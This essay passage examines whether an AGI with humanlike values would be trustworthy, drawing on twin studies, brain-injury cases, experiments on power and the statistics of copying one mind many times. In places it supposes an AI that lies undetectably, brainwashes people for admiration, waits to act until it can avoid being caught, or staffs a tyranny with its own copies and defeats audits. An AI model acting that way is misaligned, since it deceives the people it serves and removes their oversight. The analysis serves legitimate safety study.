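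That still leaves a lot to explain. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists mutations during life, random changes in how genes are switched on and off, and other random processes, which the formula all counts as "environment". Luck in life also contributes, as when one twin makes a friend who later introduces her to her husband. Things researchers can measure, such as parents treating two children differently, don't seem to contribute much. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer called this possibility the "gloomy prospect", because it leaves little hope of tracing why a particular person turned out as they did.

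The formulas can also fail when genes act in combination. Fraternal twins share half of their varying genes, but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes. If a trait depended entirely on pairs of genes acting together, an identical-twin correlation of 0.5 would come with a fraternal-twin correlation of only 0.125. The formulas would then give a genetic share of 0.75 and a shared-environment share of −0.25, and a negative share is impossible. Byrnes mentions a study of divorce that got a negative shared-environment figure and reported it as zero.

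He suspects that such interactions are common in personality and mental health, because different causes can lead to the same outcome. For example, he thinks doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two different groups, one with uncontrolled anger and the other with unusually low arousal. The effects of genes for anger and genes for low arousal would not simply add up. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a supporting meta-analysis in which heritability estimates averaged 47% in twin studies but 22% in family and adoption studies. The meta-analysis attributed the gap to interactions between genes.

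The largest collection of twin results supports the simpler view. According to *Missing compared to what?*, Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 publications covering almost 18,000 traits and more than 14.5 million twin pairs. On average, h² was 0.49 and c² was 0.17, and they found little sign of substantial interactions between genes. But these averages include physical as well as behavioural traits, and Byrnes agrees that the effects of genes mostly add up for height or blood pressure.

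The percentages depend heavily on the method and the sample. For Polderman's cognitive traits, simple formulas gave a heritability (h²) of 0.55, while a full statistical model gave 0.47. A Danish study, *Mapping the heritability of disease*, got an average of 0.445 from its twins, compared with 0.593 in Polderman's data. These estimates vary too much to support a figure more precise than "about half", which *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* gives for behaviour.

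### Callous children and deprived children

Genes may matter even more for callousness, at least in childhood. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) asked teachers to rate 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins. They selected the most callous children, roughly the top tenth, and estimated that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between this group and the average child. The shared environment accounted for none of it.

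They also looked at children who behaved badly, through fighting, stealing or bullying, for example. Genes accounted for 81% of the difference in behaviour when these children were also callous, but 30% for the others, for whom family mattered about as much as genes. So the same bad behaviour seems to have different causes in different children, as in Byrnes's example of antisocial adults. However, a callous seven-year-old is not the same as a psychopathic adult, and teachers may rate identical twins as more alike than they are.

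Parents have little influence on traits like callousness, which Byrnes attributes to how children learn. Lying, bullying and showing off are obvious things to try, and by adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours in which to try them. People keep doing whatever they find rewarding overall, so their drives affect these behaviors more than their parents' advice does. Parents have much more influence over things a child might never otherwise discover, such as an obscure hobby or a small town to live in.

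Politics and religion fit this pattern quite well. Byrnes cites twin research in which the home strongly affected people's choice of party and religion, but not how liberal or conservative they were. If this research is right, family and neighbourhood supply many of the labels for people's values, and temperament has more to do with how they live under those labels.

Childhood could still be important, because heritability is only about differences between people. Genes are the reason nearly everyone has two arms, but the heritability of arm number is low because most exceptions are due to accidents. Similarly, if nearly every child in a study has an adult who comes when they cry, that care could be essential for developing sympathy even if c² is zero.

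Children in Romania's severely deprived orphanages went without such care. After the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989, families abroad adopted children who had spent their first months or years there. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed 165 of them, all adopted in Britain, into young adulthood. Those who had left the orphanages before they were six months old did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to have poor attention, symptoms of autism and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, and these problems often lasted. Yet about a fifth of this group had no such problems at any age.

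A study in Bucharest came closer to measuring values. Researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in institutions to good foster homes. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed them at about age 12. Children who had spent time in institutions were more callous on average than children who never had. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those who were not, but the researchers found no such benefit for the girls. Because the assignment was random, genetic differences are unlikely to explain the difference among the boys.

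Twin research and the orphanage studies therefore don't conflict. Upbringing explains little of the variation in adult temperament across the homes that twin researchers usually study, but it can have large effects in conditions far outside that range. An AGI's experience could differ from life in an ordinary home even more than life in an orphanage does, so low values of c² are no reason to think its upbringing wouldn't matter.

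### Does heritability mean that values are built in?

In 2022, AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of human values. Like Byrnes, they argue that people learn their values, guided by fairly simple innate reward circuits. For example, genes could hardly wire in a fear of death directly, because people form the concept of death during their lives, and it doesn't end up in exactly the same neurons in everyone.

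Turner and Pope find this encouraging. Most people come to care about others, and some care about animals far weaker than themselves. They argue that if simple circuits can produce such minds, there must be a mechanism that does it, and engineers could study that mechanism as the Wright brothers studied birds, without repeating the evolution that produced it. They also treat the variation between people as useful evidence, because comparing a vegan with someone indifferent to animals might reveal what causes the difference.

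Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He listed dozens of heritable values and habits, from moral intuitions and religious belief to infidelity and violent crime, and put the heritability of political values at about 40%. He added that genetic influence often grows with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and that of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. He argued that genetic influence should shrink with age if genes only set up a few circuits before birth and experience did the rest. Brain scans also show that genes affect wiring throughout the cortex, not only in the older regions below it.

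Byrnes, whose work had influenced shard theory, replied that genes can make people's cortexes differ even if each cortex learns everything from scratch. If people inherit different reward functions, they will gradually settle into different lives. A girl with an innate leaning towards authoritarian politics won't be an authoritarian child if nobody around her has defended such views, but by 40 she will have heard the arguments and liked them. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of drive could produce such a leaning. Pope compared people to programs that learn from reward. Such a program acts at random before training, and its reward function gains influence only as it learns.

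Byrnes replies that genes can determine which regions of the cortex connect to which while leaving the content to learning, just as programmers choose the layout of an artificial network and then start it with random connections. He also doubts that the genome has room for much more, since people have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

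Byrnes and Pope have the stronger argument about heritability. Bishop play would be highly heritable among the imaginary chess programs, although none of them inherits any knowledge of bishops. Miller's figures would refute a theory that everyone has the same reward circuits, but Pope says he never held that theory. He points out that breeders could domesticate foxes only because foxes already varied in what they found rewarding.

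Miller's argument about development is harder to answer. A child's lungs need air to grow properly, but they don't learn their structure from the air. Similarly, genes might build complicated social abilities by relying on things that every human childhood has contained, such as gravity, parents and playmates. In that case a brain could learn a great deal and still develop much the same abilities in every normal home. It might fail to develop them if one of those things were missing, which is at least consistent with what happened to the Romanian children.

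All three men accept that innate rewards differ from person to person, so Turner and Pope's observation that people reliably learn to care offers only limited reassurance. People reliably come to care about somebody, but how much they care about strangers varies a great deal, as the dictator games show. The reward circuits that make most people love their children are compatible with complete indifference to their neighbors.

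### Injuries, drugs and missing genes

Twin studies cover ordinary variation, and engineers copying a brain would probably make mistakes that fall outside that range. Brain injuries, drugs and rare genetic conditions give some idea of what such mistakes might do.

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, as infants. A vehicle had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had roughly normal intelligence and grew up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who turned out normally. Yet they lied, stole and attacked people, showed little remorse, and didn't learn from punishment. One of them, a woman, had a baby and neglected it dangerously.

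Adults who suffer similar damage often start making terrible decisions in their own lives, but they can usually still explain what is right and wrong. These two people reasoned about moral problems like much younger children. The researchers concluded that the early damage had prevented them from acquiring moral knowledge.

The injuries damaged part of the Learning Subsystem but spared the brainstem, so copying human drives correctly might not be enough if part of the learning system worked badly. This kind of damage can have these effects, but two patients are too few to tell how often it does.

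Drugs for Parkinson's disease change something closer to a single setting. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in signalling reward, and drugs called dopamine agonists partly replace its effect. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or binge eating in 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist, compared with 6.9% of the other patients. The study compared patients at a single point in time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but doctors have often seen the compulsions fade after patients reduce or stop the drug.

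Read and colleagues rely on a distinction between wanting something and enjoying it, which may explain these cases. The two depend on different brain circuits, so a drug could make a retired teacher want to gamble all night without making gambling any more fun. His opinion of gambling might not change either, and many patients are horrified by what they have done. An engineer who set one reward signal slightly too high might therefore get a mind whose stated values looked fine but whose behaviour did not match them. However, more than four fifths of the patients on these drugs had none of the four compulsions.

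Williams syndrome affects the social drives more directly. People with the condition lack one copy of about 26 genes on chromosome 7. Many are extraordinarily friendly, and as children they'll walk up to strangers and start talking. People with an extra copy of the same stretch of DNA tend towards the opposite, with high rates of social and separation anxiety. It looks very much as though genes can raise or lower sociability.

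Andreia Santos and colleagues (2010) found hints that the missing genes can change a person's attitudes as well. They told stories to 20 white children with Williams syndrome and 20 without it, and asked them to pick from pictures the naughty or nice person in each story. Most of the children without the syndrome favoured white people. Those with it showed no racial bias, though they still held the usual stereotypes about boys and girls. The researchers suggested that racial bias, unlike gender stereotyping, depends on social fear, which children with the syndrome mostly lack. The study was small, and the syndrome also causes intellectual disability, so these children may have understood the task differently.

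Being friendlier doesn't make someone a better person, or even more successful with other people. Many people with Williams syndrome struggle to keep friends, and many have severe anxiety about things other than strangers. The missing genes also cause heart problems and poor spatial skills. A designer who wanted only the friendliness would have to separate it from everything else those genes affect.

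Some drastic changes to the brain affect a person's character surprisingly little. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex. Eileen Vining and colleagues (1997) reviewed 58 such operations at Johns Hopkins Hospital and were awed by how well the children kept their memories, personalities and sense of humour. The doctors knew the children and were reporting their impressions, not testing the children's values, but a change in character as severe as the one in Anderson's patients would have been hard to miss.

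A woman known as S.M. is a more precise counterexample. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, which lies deep in each half of the brain and helps to produce fear. She has trouble recognising fear in faces, as people with psychopathy tend to, and hardly feels any herself. When Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a haunted house, she poked an actor dressed as a monster in the head and startled them. Her case suggests that poor recognition of fear isn't enough to make someone callous, because two clinical psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition described her as a resilient, even heroic survivor of a hard life.

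These cases suggest that the size of a change to the brain is a poor guide to how much a person's values will change. A child who loses half of her cortex can remain recognisably herself, but a much smaller injury can leave a child without a conscience if it happens in the wrong place at the wrong age. An engineer who had copied 99% of the brain's design would therefore still need to know how the remaining 1% affects values.

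## What a humanlike mind lets us predict, and how power changes it

Suppose engineers avoided all these mistakes and built an AGI whose mind was as human as anyone's. They would know roughly as much about its character as parents know about a newborn's. They could still predict a good deal, because people everywhere are alike in some ways.

### What nearly everyone shares

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed hundreds of features he believed every known society has, including gossip, jokes, promises, sexual jealousy and a distinction between right and wrong. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) later searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came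 from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone.

A truly human AGI would therefore almost certainly:

- want many different things, and lose interest in most of them for a while once it had them;
- care more about some people than others, and sort them into insiders and outsiders;
- have ideas about right and wrong, resent being cheated, and want certain people to think well of it;
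- lie sometimes, make excuses for itself, and collect money, allies and influence, which help with almost any plan.

Herd points out in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that people already have many of the properties that make AGI frightening, including deceptiveness and strong goals, and that they are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities.

Something true of every society also may not be true of every person. Every society has murderers, even though all societies condemn murder. Someone with psychopathy may not care what anyone thinks of him, though he'll still want money and company. Almost nobody lacks everything on the list, so it does narrow the range of values a human mind could have, but it doesn't help predict whether that mind will tell the truth on a particular occasion.

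### From character to a single act

The engineers could test the AGI's character, as employers test applicants. Suppose it scores higher on honesty than 98% of people.

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one setting was only a little more likely than others to cheat in another, and the average correlation between two tests of honesty was about 0.23. Walter Mischel drew on such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) to argue that the traits psychologists measure seldom correlate at more than about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation.

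A correlation of 0.3 between a trait and a behaviour only slightly improves predictions of that behaviour. If you know nothing about a person, your best guess is that they will behave like the average person, and your typical error will be one standard deviation. Knowing a trait that correlates at r with the behaviour reduces that error to √(1 − r²) standard deviations. For r = 0.3, this is about 0.95, a reduction of only about 5%.

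| Correlation between trait and act | How much the spread narrows | Chance that someone above average on the trait acts above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

The very honest AGI, at two standard deviations above average, would still have about a one in four chance of behaving less honestly than the average person on any given occasion. (This and the last column of the table assume bell curves.)

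Mischel's critics replied that situations don't predict much better. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) found equivalent correlations of around 0.4 in some famous experiments on how situations affect behavior, including Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks.

William Fleeson (2001) helped to settle the argument by asking students several times a day, for about two weeks, how talkative, hardworking or friendly they were being. A typical student's behaviour varied at least as much from one occasion to the next as students' averages differed from each other, so students who were usually quiet were sometimes very talkative. But each student's average hardly changed from one week to the next.

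Averages are stable because chance influences on each occasion tend to cancel out. If single acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 and 20 acts, the averages correlate at 0.86. So 20 tests of a child's honesty would predict her average in the next 20 very well, although one test barely predicts another.

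With enough tests, engineers could learn how a humanlike AGI usually behaves. Knowing someone's usual behavior is enough when hiring a shop assistant, because one bad afternoon does little harm. It's much less reassuring when a single act could do permanent damage. Usual behavior is also a reliable guide only while the AGI's circumstances stay roughly the same, since 20 tests in a classroom may not reveal what a child would do as head of the school.

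Mischel later distinguished strong situations from weak ones. A red light is a strong situation, where almost all drivers stop whatever their temperament. Weak situations have few constraints, so individual differences matter more. Someone who answers to nobody is in a very weak situation, and a cruel streak that would hardly show in an office might determine most of what he does.

### Does power corrupt, or reveal?

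Power can reveal what people wanted all along by removing constraints, but it might also change what they want. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students real power over other people's money.

In the first experiment, 162 students acted as leaders. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points so that the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some could also take an extra 150 points, in which case their followers lost a total of 180.

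Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. That chance rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

The selfish options always took six points from followers for every five the leader gained. A leader who valued a follower's point at a fifth of her own would have chosen selfishly in every condition, and one who valued it at nine tenths would never have done so. Concern for others therefore can't be a fixed weight of this kind. But the results don't prove that power changed anyone's character. Three followers shared the loss, so each lost only a third as much, which may have made the selfish choice feel less cruel. And if a leader feels the same guilt however much she takes, 150 points could outweigh that guilt when 50 did not.

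The second experiment tracked 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, only 3% of participants said a responsible leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. After five decisions, they gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers, and after ten they gave the same leaders the more lucrative selfish option. The chance that one of these leaders would choose selfishly all five times rose from 20% in the first five decisions to 25% in the next five and 39% in the last five. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

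Most leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand took it at least once in the last ten decisions, including 81% of the high-power group and 53% of the low-power group. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. Mead (2018) suspected that power might have this effect by increasing people's sense of entitlement, most of all in those with high testosterone.

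Power may also affect how people think about right and wrong. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way.

The best evidence that power reveals character comes from DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?* They measured moral identity, which is how central qualities such as fairness and kindness are to someone's sense of self. In a survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful behaved more selfishly at work if their moral identity was weak, and less selfishly if it was strong.

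They then asked 102 students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Feeling powerful seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of the choice, and those with a weak one less alert to it.

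Bendahan and colleagues point out that remembering power is a poor substitute for having it, and students may guess the purpose of an experiment that asks them to remember it. The leaders in their own Swiss experiment had real power, so their results are the better guide to what power does. But moral identity and honesty are different measures, so one might protect people from being corrupted by power even if the other doesn't. An employer checking whether someone could be trusted with power would probably start with honesty, which in the Swiss experiment predicted who behaved well at first but not who continued to.

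### Why absolute rulers are a biased sample

The Swiss leaders controlled at most three people and a few dozen dollars. The only evidence about anything close to absolute power is historical, and much of it is appalling. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes how Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners.

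But Stalin wasn't picked at random to rule the Soviet Union. Althaus and Baumann argue that narcissistic and manipulative people are often obsessed with gaining power, and that their traits may also help them get it. Suppose that 1% of people are ruthless and that they are 20 times as likely as anyone else to become dictators. Then about 17% of dictators would be ruthless even if power never changed anybody. If ruthless people were 100 times as likely to become dictators, about half of all dictators would be ruthless.

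Historians' judgments add another bias. Althaus and Baumann note that people probably look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies could also explain some of the atrocities. They also give examples of milder autocrats, including Marcus Aurelius, Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who dominated Singapore for three decades.

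Hereditary monarchs are a somewhat better sample, because they didn't have to fight for power. They ranged from conscientious administrators to monsters, but they had grown up at court expecting to rule.

To test whether a ruler's character matters, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) looked at 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. Economic growth often changed after the death of an autocrat, but they found little effect in democracies. This is what Mischel's idea of weak situations would predict, since an individual's qualities matter most where the fewest people can say no.

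An AGI that a company had put in charge of something would be more like an heir than a usurper, so judging it by the record of dictators may make it look worse than it is. That record would be much more relevant if the AGI had seized power for itself.

### If nobody could catch you

Much ordinary decency might depend on the risk of being found out. Jason Dana and colleagues (2006) had 40 people decide how to split $10 with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger ever hearing of the game. Eleven accepted. A purely selfish person would have stayed and kept all $10, and a generous one would have shared it. Those who left seem to have cared mainly about not disappointing someone. In a second experiment, when the stranger would never learn where the money came from, only one of 24 players took the $9.

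Byrnes worries about what a superintelligent AI with this kind of motive would do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the problem as an argument in his own head between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist's first example is people's desire for prestige. A superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then rebuild their brains so that they could adore it more. The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which stops him because getting caught is at least conceivable. A far more capable mind could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would never imagine getting caught, and nothing would stop it from lying.

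The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which doesn't need an audience. People try to live up to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, without planning to brainwash the figure they admire. Byrnes worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, but he hardly cares if he annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he's right. So he fears failing to be the honest person he believes he is.

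The pessimist answers that pride can perhaps work alone for a while, but it needs occasional contact with real approval and blame. People's thinking and behavior deteriorate in isolation, and when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. He adds that if humans do need this contact, perhaps engineers could find the setting responsible and change it in an AGI.

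The pessimist doubts that they could, because any learning mind faces a dilemma. If an AGI keeps adjusting its sense of right and wrong in response to people's reactions, it may eventually find ways to get those reactions without the conduct people meant to reward. If it stops adjusting, its old feelings may no longer fit its new understanding of the world.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of mind. He distinguishes them from fear of punishment. A ruthless AI that was only afraid of getting caught would wait to act until it had a good plan.

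The same issue comes up in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of how far human values conflict. One participant argues that society runs mostly on self-interest, and that even a completely selfish baker will sell you bread and obey the law because cheats usually get caught. Another answers that business depends on most people behaving decently when nobody is looking. The selfish baker is predictable only as long as his customers can go elsewhere or call the police, so the argument for trusting him would no longer hold if he could take their money without consequences.

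Society doesn't always restrain people, either. In a comment under his 2025 essay, Herd wrote that he no longer thinks the approach in the 2017 paper he co-wrote is enough to align even a fairly humanlike AGI. He says that engineers probably won't manage to copy human social instincts, and that even if they did, people are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AGI wouldn't share.

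Herd thinks slavery and genocide arise from a combination of psychopathy, mistaken belief and fear. Psychopathic people help start them. Others persuade themselves that the victims aren't really human, which lets them avoid a fight with their peers and still think of themselves as good. Some know better but go along because they fear for their families.

One well-documented case fits part of this account. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. Only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at once. Most of the battalion were middle-aged men from Hamburg with no special record of violence, and they killed around 1,500 people that day. According to the historian Christopher Browning, many didn't want to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades. The wish for approval,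 which makes people keep promises in peacetime, helped lead these men to commit murder.

### Whether reflection brings people together

People outgrow some of their faults by thinking about them. If everyone who thought for long enough reached the same values, it would matter much less which human an AGI resembled.

Yudkowsky has seemed sympathetic to this idea. He wrote that if brain damage had stopped him caring about others, he would take a pill to repair it. He thought a fully informed psychopath might do the same, though he allowed that some might refuse.

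The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), calls the idea that human values would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with slightly wrong values might create a worthless future, because two sets of values that agree in ordinary cases can favor very different outcomes when a powerful mind pursues each to its extreme. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to people.

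Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would feed a starving child and ban torture. With unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer a universe with nobody in it. More thought could make each of them more consistent without bringing their values closer together.

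Byrnes gives a reason to expect this in *Valence & Normativity*. When people reason about morality, they test ideas against what attracts or repels them, and these reactions ultimately come from their innate drives. Moral problems often set one drive against another, such as compassion against revenge, so people whose drives differ in strength may settle on different answers. He expects important differences across the whole population, not just between psychopaths and everyone else.

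The order in which people think of things could matter too, unlike in mathematics, where what follows from a set of axioms doesn't depend on which theorem you prove first. A woman who decides early on to distrust her gut feelings will judge later questions differently from her equally thoughtful sister, who has decided to trust hers. Byrnes suspects that some people might keep cycling through the same views without ever settling on one.

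In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, participants reply to Carlsmith with three reasons for hope. First, people's ordinary concerns overlap a great deal; almost nobody, for example, wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Second, people's grand theories may be partly rationalisations, which they would revise if following them meant doing something monstrous. Third, people can agree on a plan without sharing goals. Even if everyone wanted food only for themselves, they would all support building a machine that fed everybody.

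The most promising reply is that many people want other people's wishes to be met. If Alice values Bob getting his way about his own life, then giving her more power doesn't make their values diverge in the same way. One participant writes that values tied together like this don't diverge at the extremes, but adds that this would require picking the right human. Some people care very little about what others want.

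Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips, but he doubts that anyone should have to rely on this. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and divided powers prevent anyone from imposing theirs on everyone else. Another participant in the discussion wouldn't trust even himself with unlimited power. He only knows how to reflect among equals who can tell him he's wrong, and a mind with no equals wouldn't have that help.

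### Cleverness and kindness

A more intelligent mind might be morally better, because it would make fewer mistakes about the consequences of its actions and see through more bad excuses. People with criminal convictions score somewhat lower than average on intelligence tests. But that may be partly because intelligent people have better ways to make money than crime, and are harder to catch when they do commit crimes.

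Direct measures of character show little connection with intelligence. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples and found that intelligence had close to zero correlation with psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. At Nuremberg, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 leading Nazis an intelligence test before their trial. All scored above the population average of 100, and they averaged about 128.

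These men had risen to the top of a modern state, so their cleverness isn't surprising. Their scores show only that intelligence didn't stop them, not that it makes people worse. The near-zero correlation among humans might not hold for a mind far more intelligent than any of them, but it gives us no reason to expect such a mind to be kind because it is clever.

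## What changes when one mind is copied many times

Neither intelligence nor reflection reliably makes a mind kind, so a lot depends on the character an AGI happens to have. Each human has their own character, but an AGI's makers could train one mind and run a million copies of it, because running another copy costs far less than training a new mind.

### One draw and a million copies

Suppose engineers build an AGI whose character matches that of an adult picked at random. (An engineered mind may well fall outside the human range, but ignoring that possibility makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) Let p be the chance that this character is dangerously callous. As an illustration and not a forecast, set p at 0.045, the pooled estimate for psychopathy among adults.

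A million independent people would include about 45,000 callous ones (1,000,000 × 0.045). The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.045 × 0.955), or about 207, so the actual number would almost always be within a few hundred of 45,000. Courts and police can plan for a number that steady, as insurers plan for house fires.

If one mind is drawn at random and copied identically a million times, there is a 95.5% chance that none of the copies are callous and a 4.5% chance that all of them are. The expected number of callous minds is still 45,000, but the standard deviation is about 207,000, a thousand times larger than for a million independent draws. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no traits in general, correlation increases the spread in the number of cases without changing the expected number.

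Copying doesn't make AGIs more callous on average. If each callous mind stole $1,000 and did no other harm, the expected loss would be the same whether the AGIs were copies of one mind or varied as people do. But the harm probably isn't proportional to the number of callous minds, because when only 4.5% of a population is callous, everyone else can lock their doors, give evidence and vote for somebody better, and nobody is left to do those things if the whole population is callous.

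The worry about uniformity is older than this example. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many firms choose applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is better than what any one firm would otherwise use. But uniformity isn't always bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against a quick analogy with single-crop farming and doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people get rejected everywhere. Hiring is very different from a million callous minds, but their warning is fair. Copying one mind is dangerous only if all the copies failing together is much worse than the same number of failures spread out.

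### How alike the copies would stay

Copies wouldn't stay identical, since one might spend years working in a nursery and another in debt collection. Suppose each mind has a callousness score with variance s², and the scores of any two copies correlate at r. This correlation is across all the minds the engineers might have chosen to copy, so r is high if copies tend to be about as callous as their original.

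To get the variance of the average score of N copies, add up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by N². The result is:

Variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) proves the formula in this form for repeated measurements of the same people. The term (1 − r)/N comes from the copies' individual quirks, which cancel out as N grows. The term r comes from what the copies share, so adding more doesn't reduce it. With r at 0.9, the variance is s² for one copy, 0.91s² for ten and 0.90s² for a million. Engineers who knew nothing about the original's character would be almost as uncertain about the average of a million copies as about a single copy.

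If the correlation between any two copies is r, N copies are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent draws, which can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.9, a million copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent draws.

Identical twins are the closest human comparison, and their scores on many traits correlate at about 0.5. If copies were correlated to the same degree, a million of them would be statistically equivalent to about two independent people. Real copies would probably be more alike than twins, at least at first, because copies made after training would start with the same training and memories, while twins begin to diverge in the womb.

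The average can hide what happens at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and "callous" means the top 4.5% of humanity, the results for a million copies are:

| Correlation between two copies' scores | Callous share in a typical (median) case | Chance that most copies are callous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated people) | 4.5% | practically zero |
| 0.5 (like identical twins) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
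| 0.9 | practically zero | 3.7% |
| 1 (no divergence) | zero | 4.5% |

If a million copies of one mind diverged as much as twins do, about 8,000 of them would usually be callous, far fewer than among a million people drawn at random. But about one time in 120, most of the copies would be callous, which never happens with a million random people.

Nobody has a brain-like AGI to copy, so the only direct evidence on whether copies diverge comes from language models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which players earned more by behaving differently from each other. The human players did so, but the language models stayed as similar as before. The study also cites research by Ashery and colleagues in which language models that interacted settled on shared conventions without anyone coordinating them,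 so contact between copies could make them more alike.

The freight simulation gave a more mixed result. The AI shippers made extremely similar choices on the first day, but how long they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. Prices, capacities and ratings all responded to what the shippers did.

Choosing a different haulier isn't a change of values, though. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning throughout its life, so its copies might diverge more than copies of a language model do. Their owner could prevent this by regularly restarting every copy from the original, which would preserve the original's character whether it was good or bad.

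### Why societies can live with callous people

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that one reason human beings need laws and can make them work is that people are roughly equal in power. Hart observed that no one can dominate others for long without cooperation, and that even the strongest person has to sleep. Thomas Hobbes had made a similar point three centuries earlier in *Leviathan*, where he wrote that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger.

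Copying can undo this rough equality without making any single mind stronger. A human tyrant has to recruit soldiers, clerks and jailers, most of whom are less callous than he is, and some of them will refuse, desert or talk to a journalist. A ruthless AI could fill all those jobs with copies of itself.

It's less clear that the copies would cooperate. A selfish man's copy wants money for itself, not for him, so a million selfish copies might cheat each other as readily as strangers do. They would cooperate reliably if they all wanted the same outcome for the world, or if they were good at enforcing bargains with each other.

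People also die, and sometimes a country can only wait for a dictator to die. Minai expects that AGIs could live far longer than people and would be able to copy their minds easily. Destroying one machine would then have little effect on a mind running on thousands of others.

Societies also depend on people watching each other. An audit works because the auditor probably isn't dishonest in the same way as the accountant. If the auditor is a copy of a dishonest accountant, the auditor will probably be dishonest too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. An applicant whom one firm has wrongly rejected can try another, but this offers much less protection if both firms use the same model.

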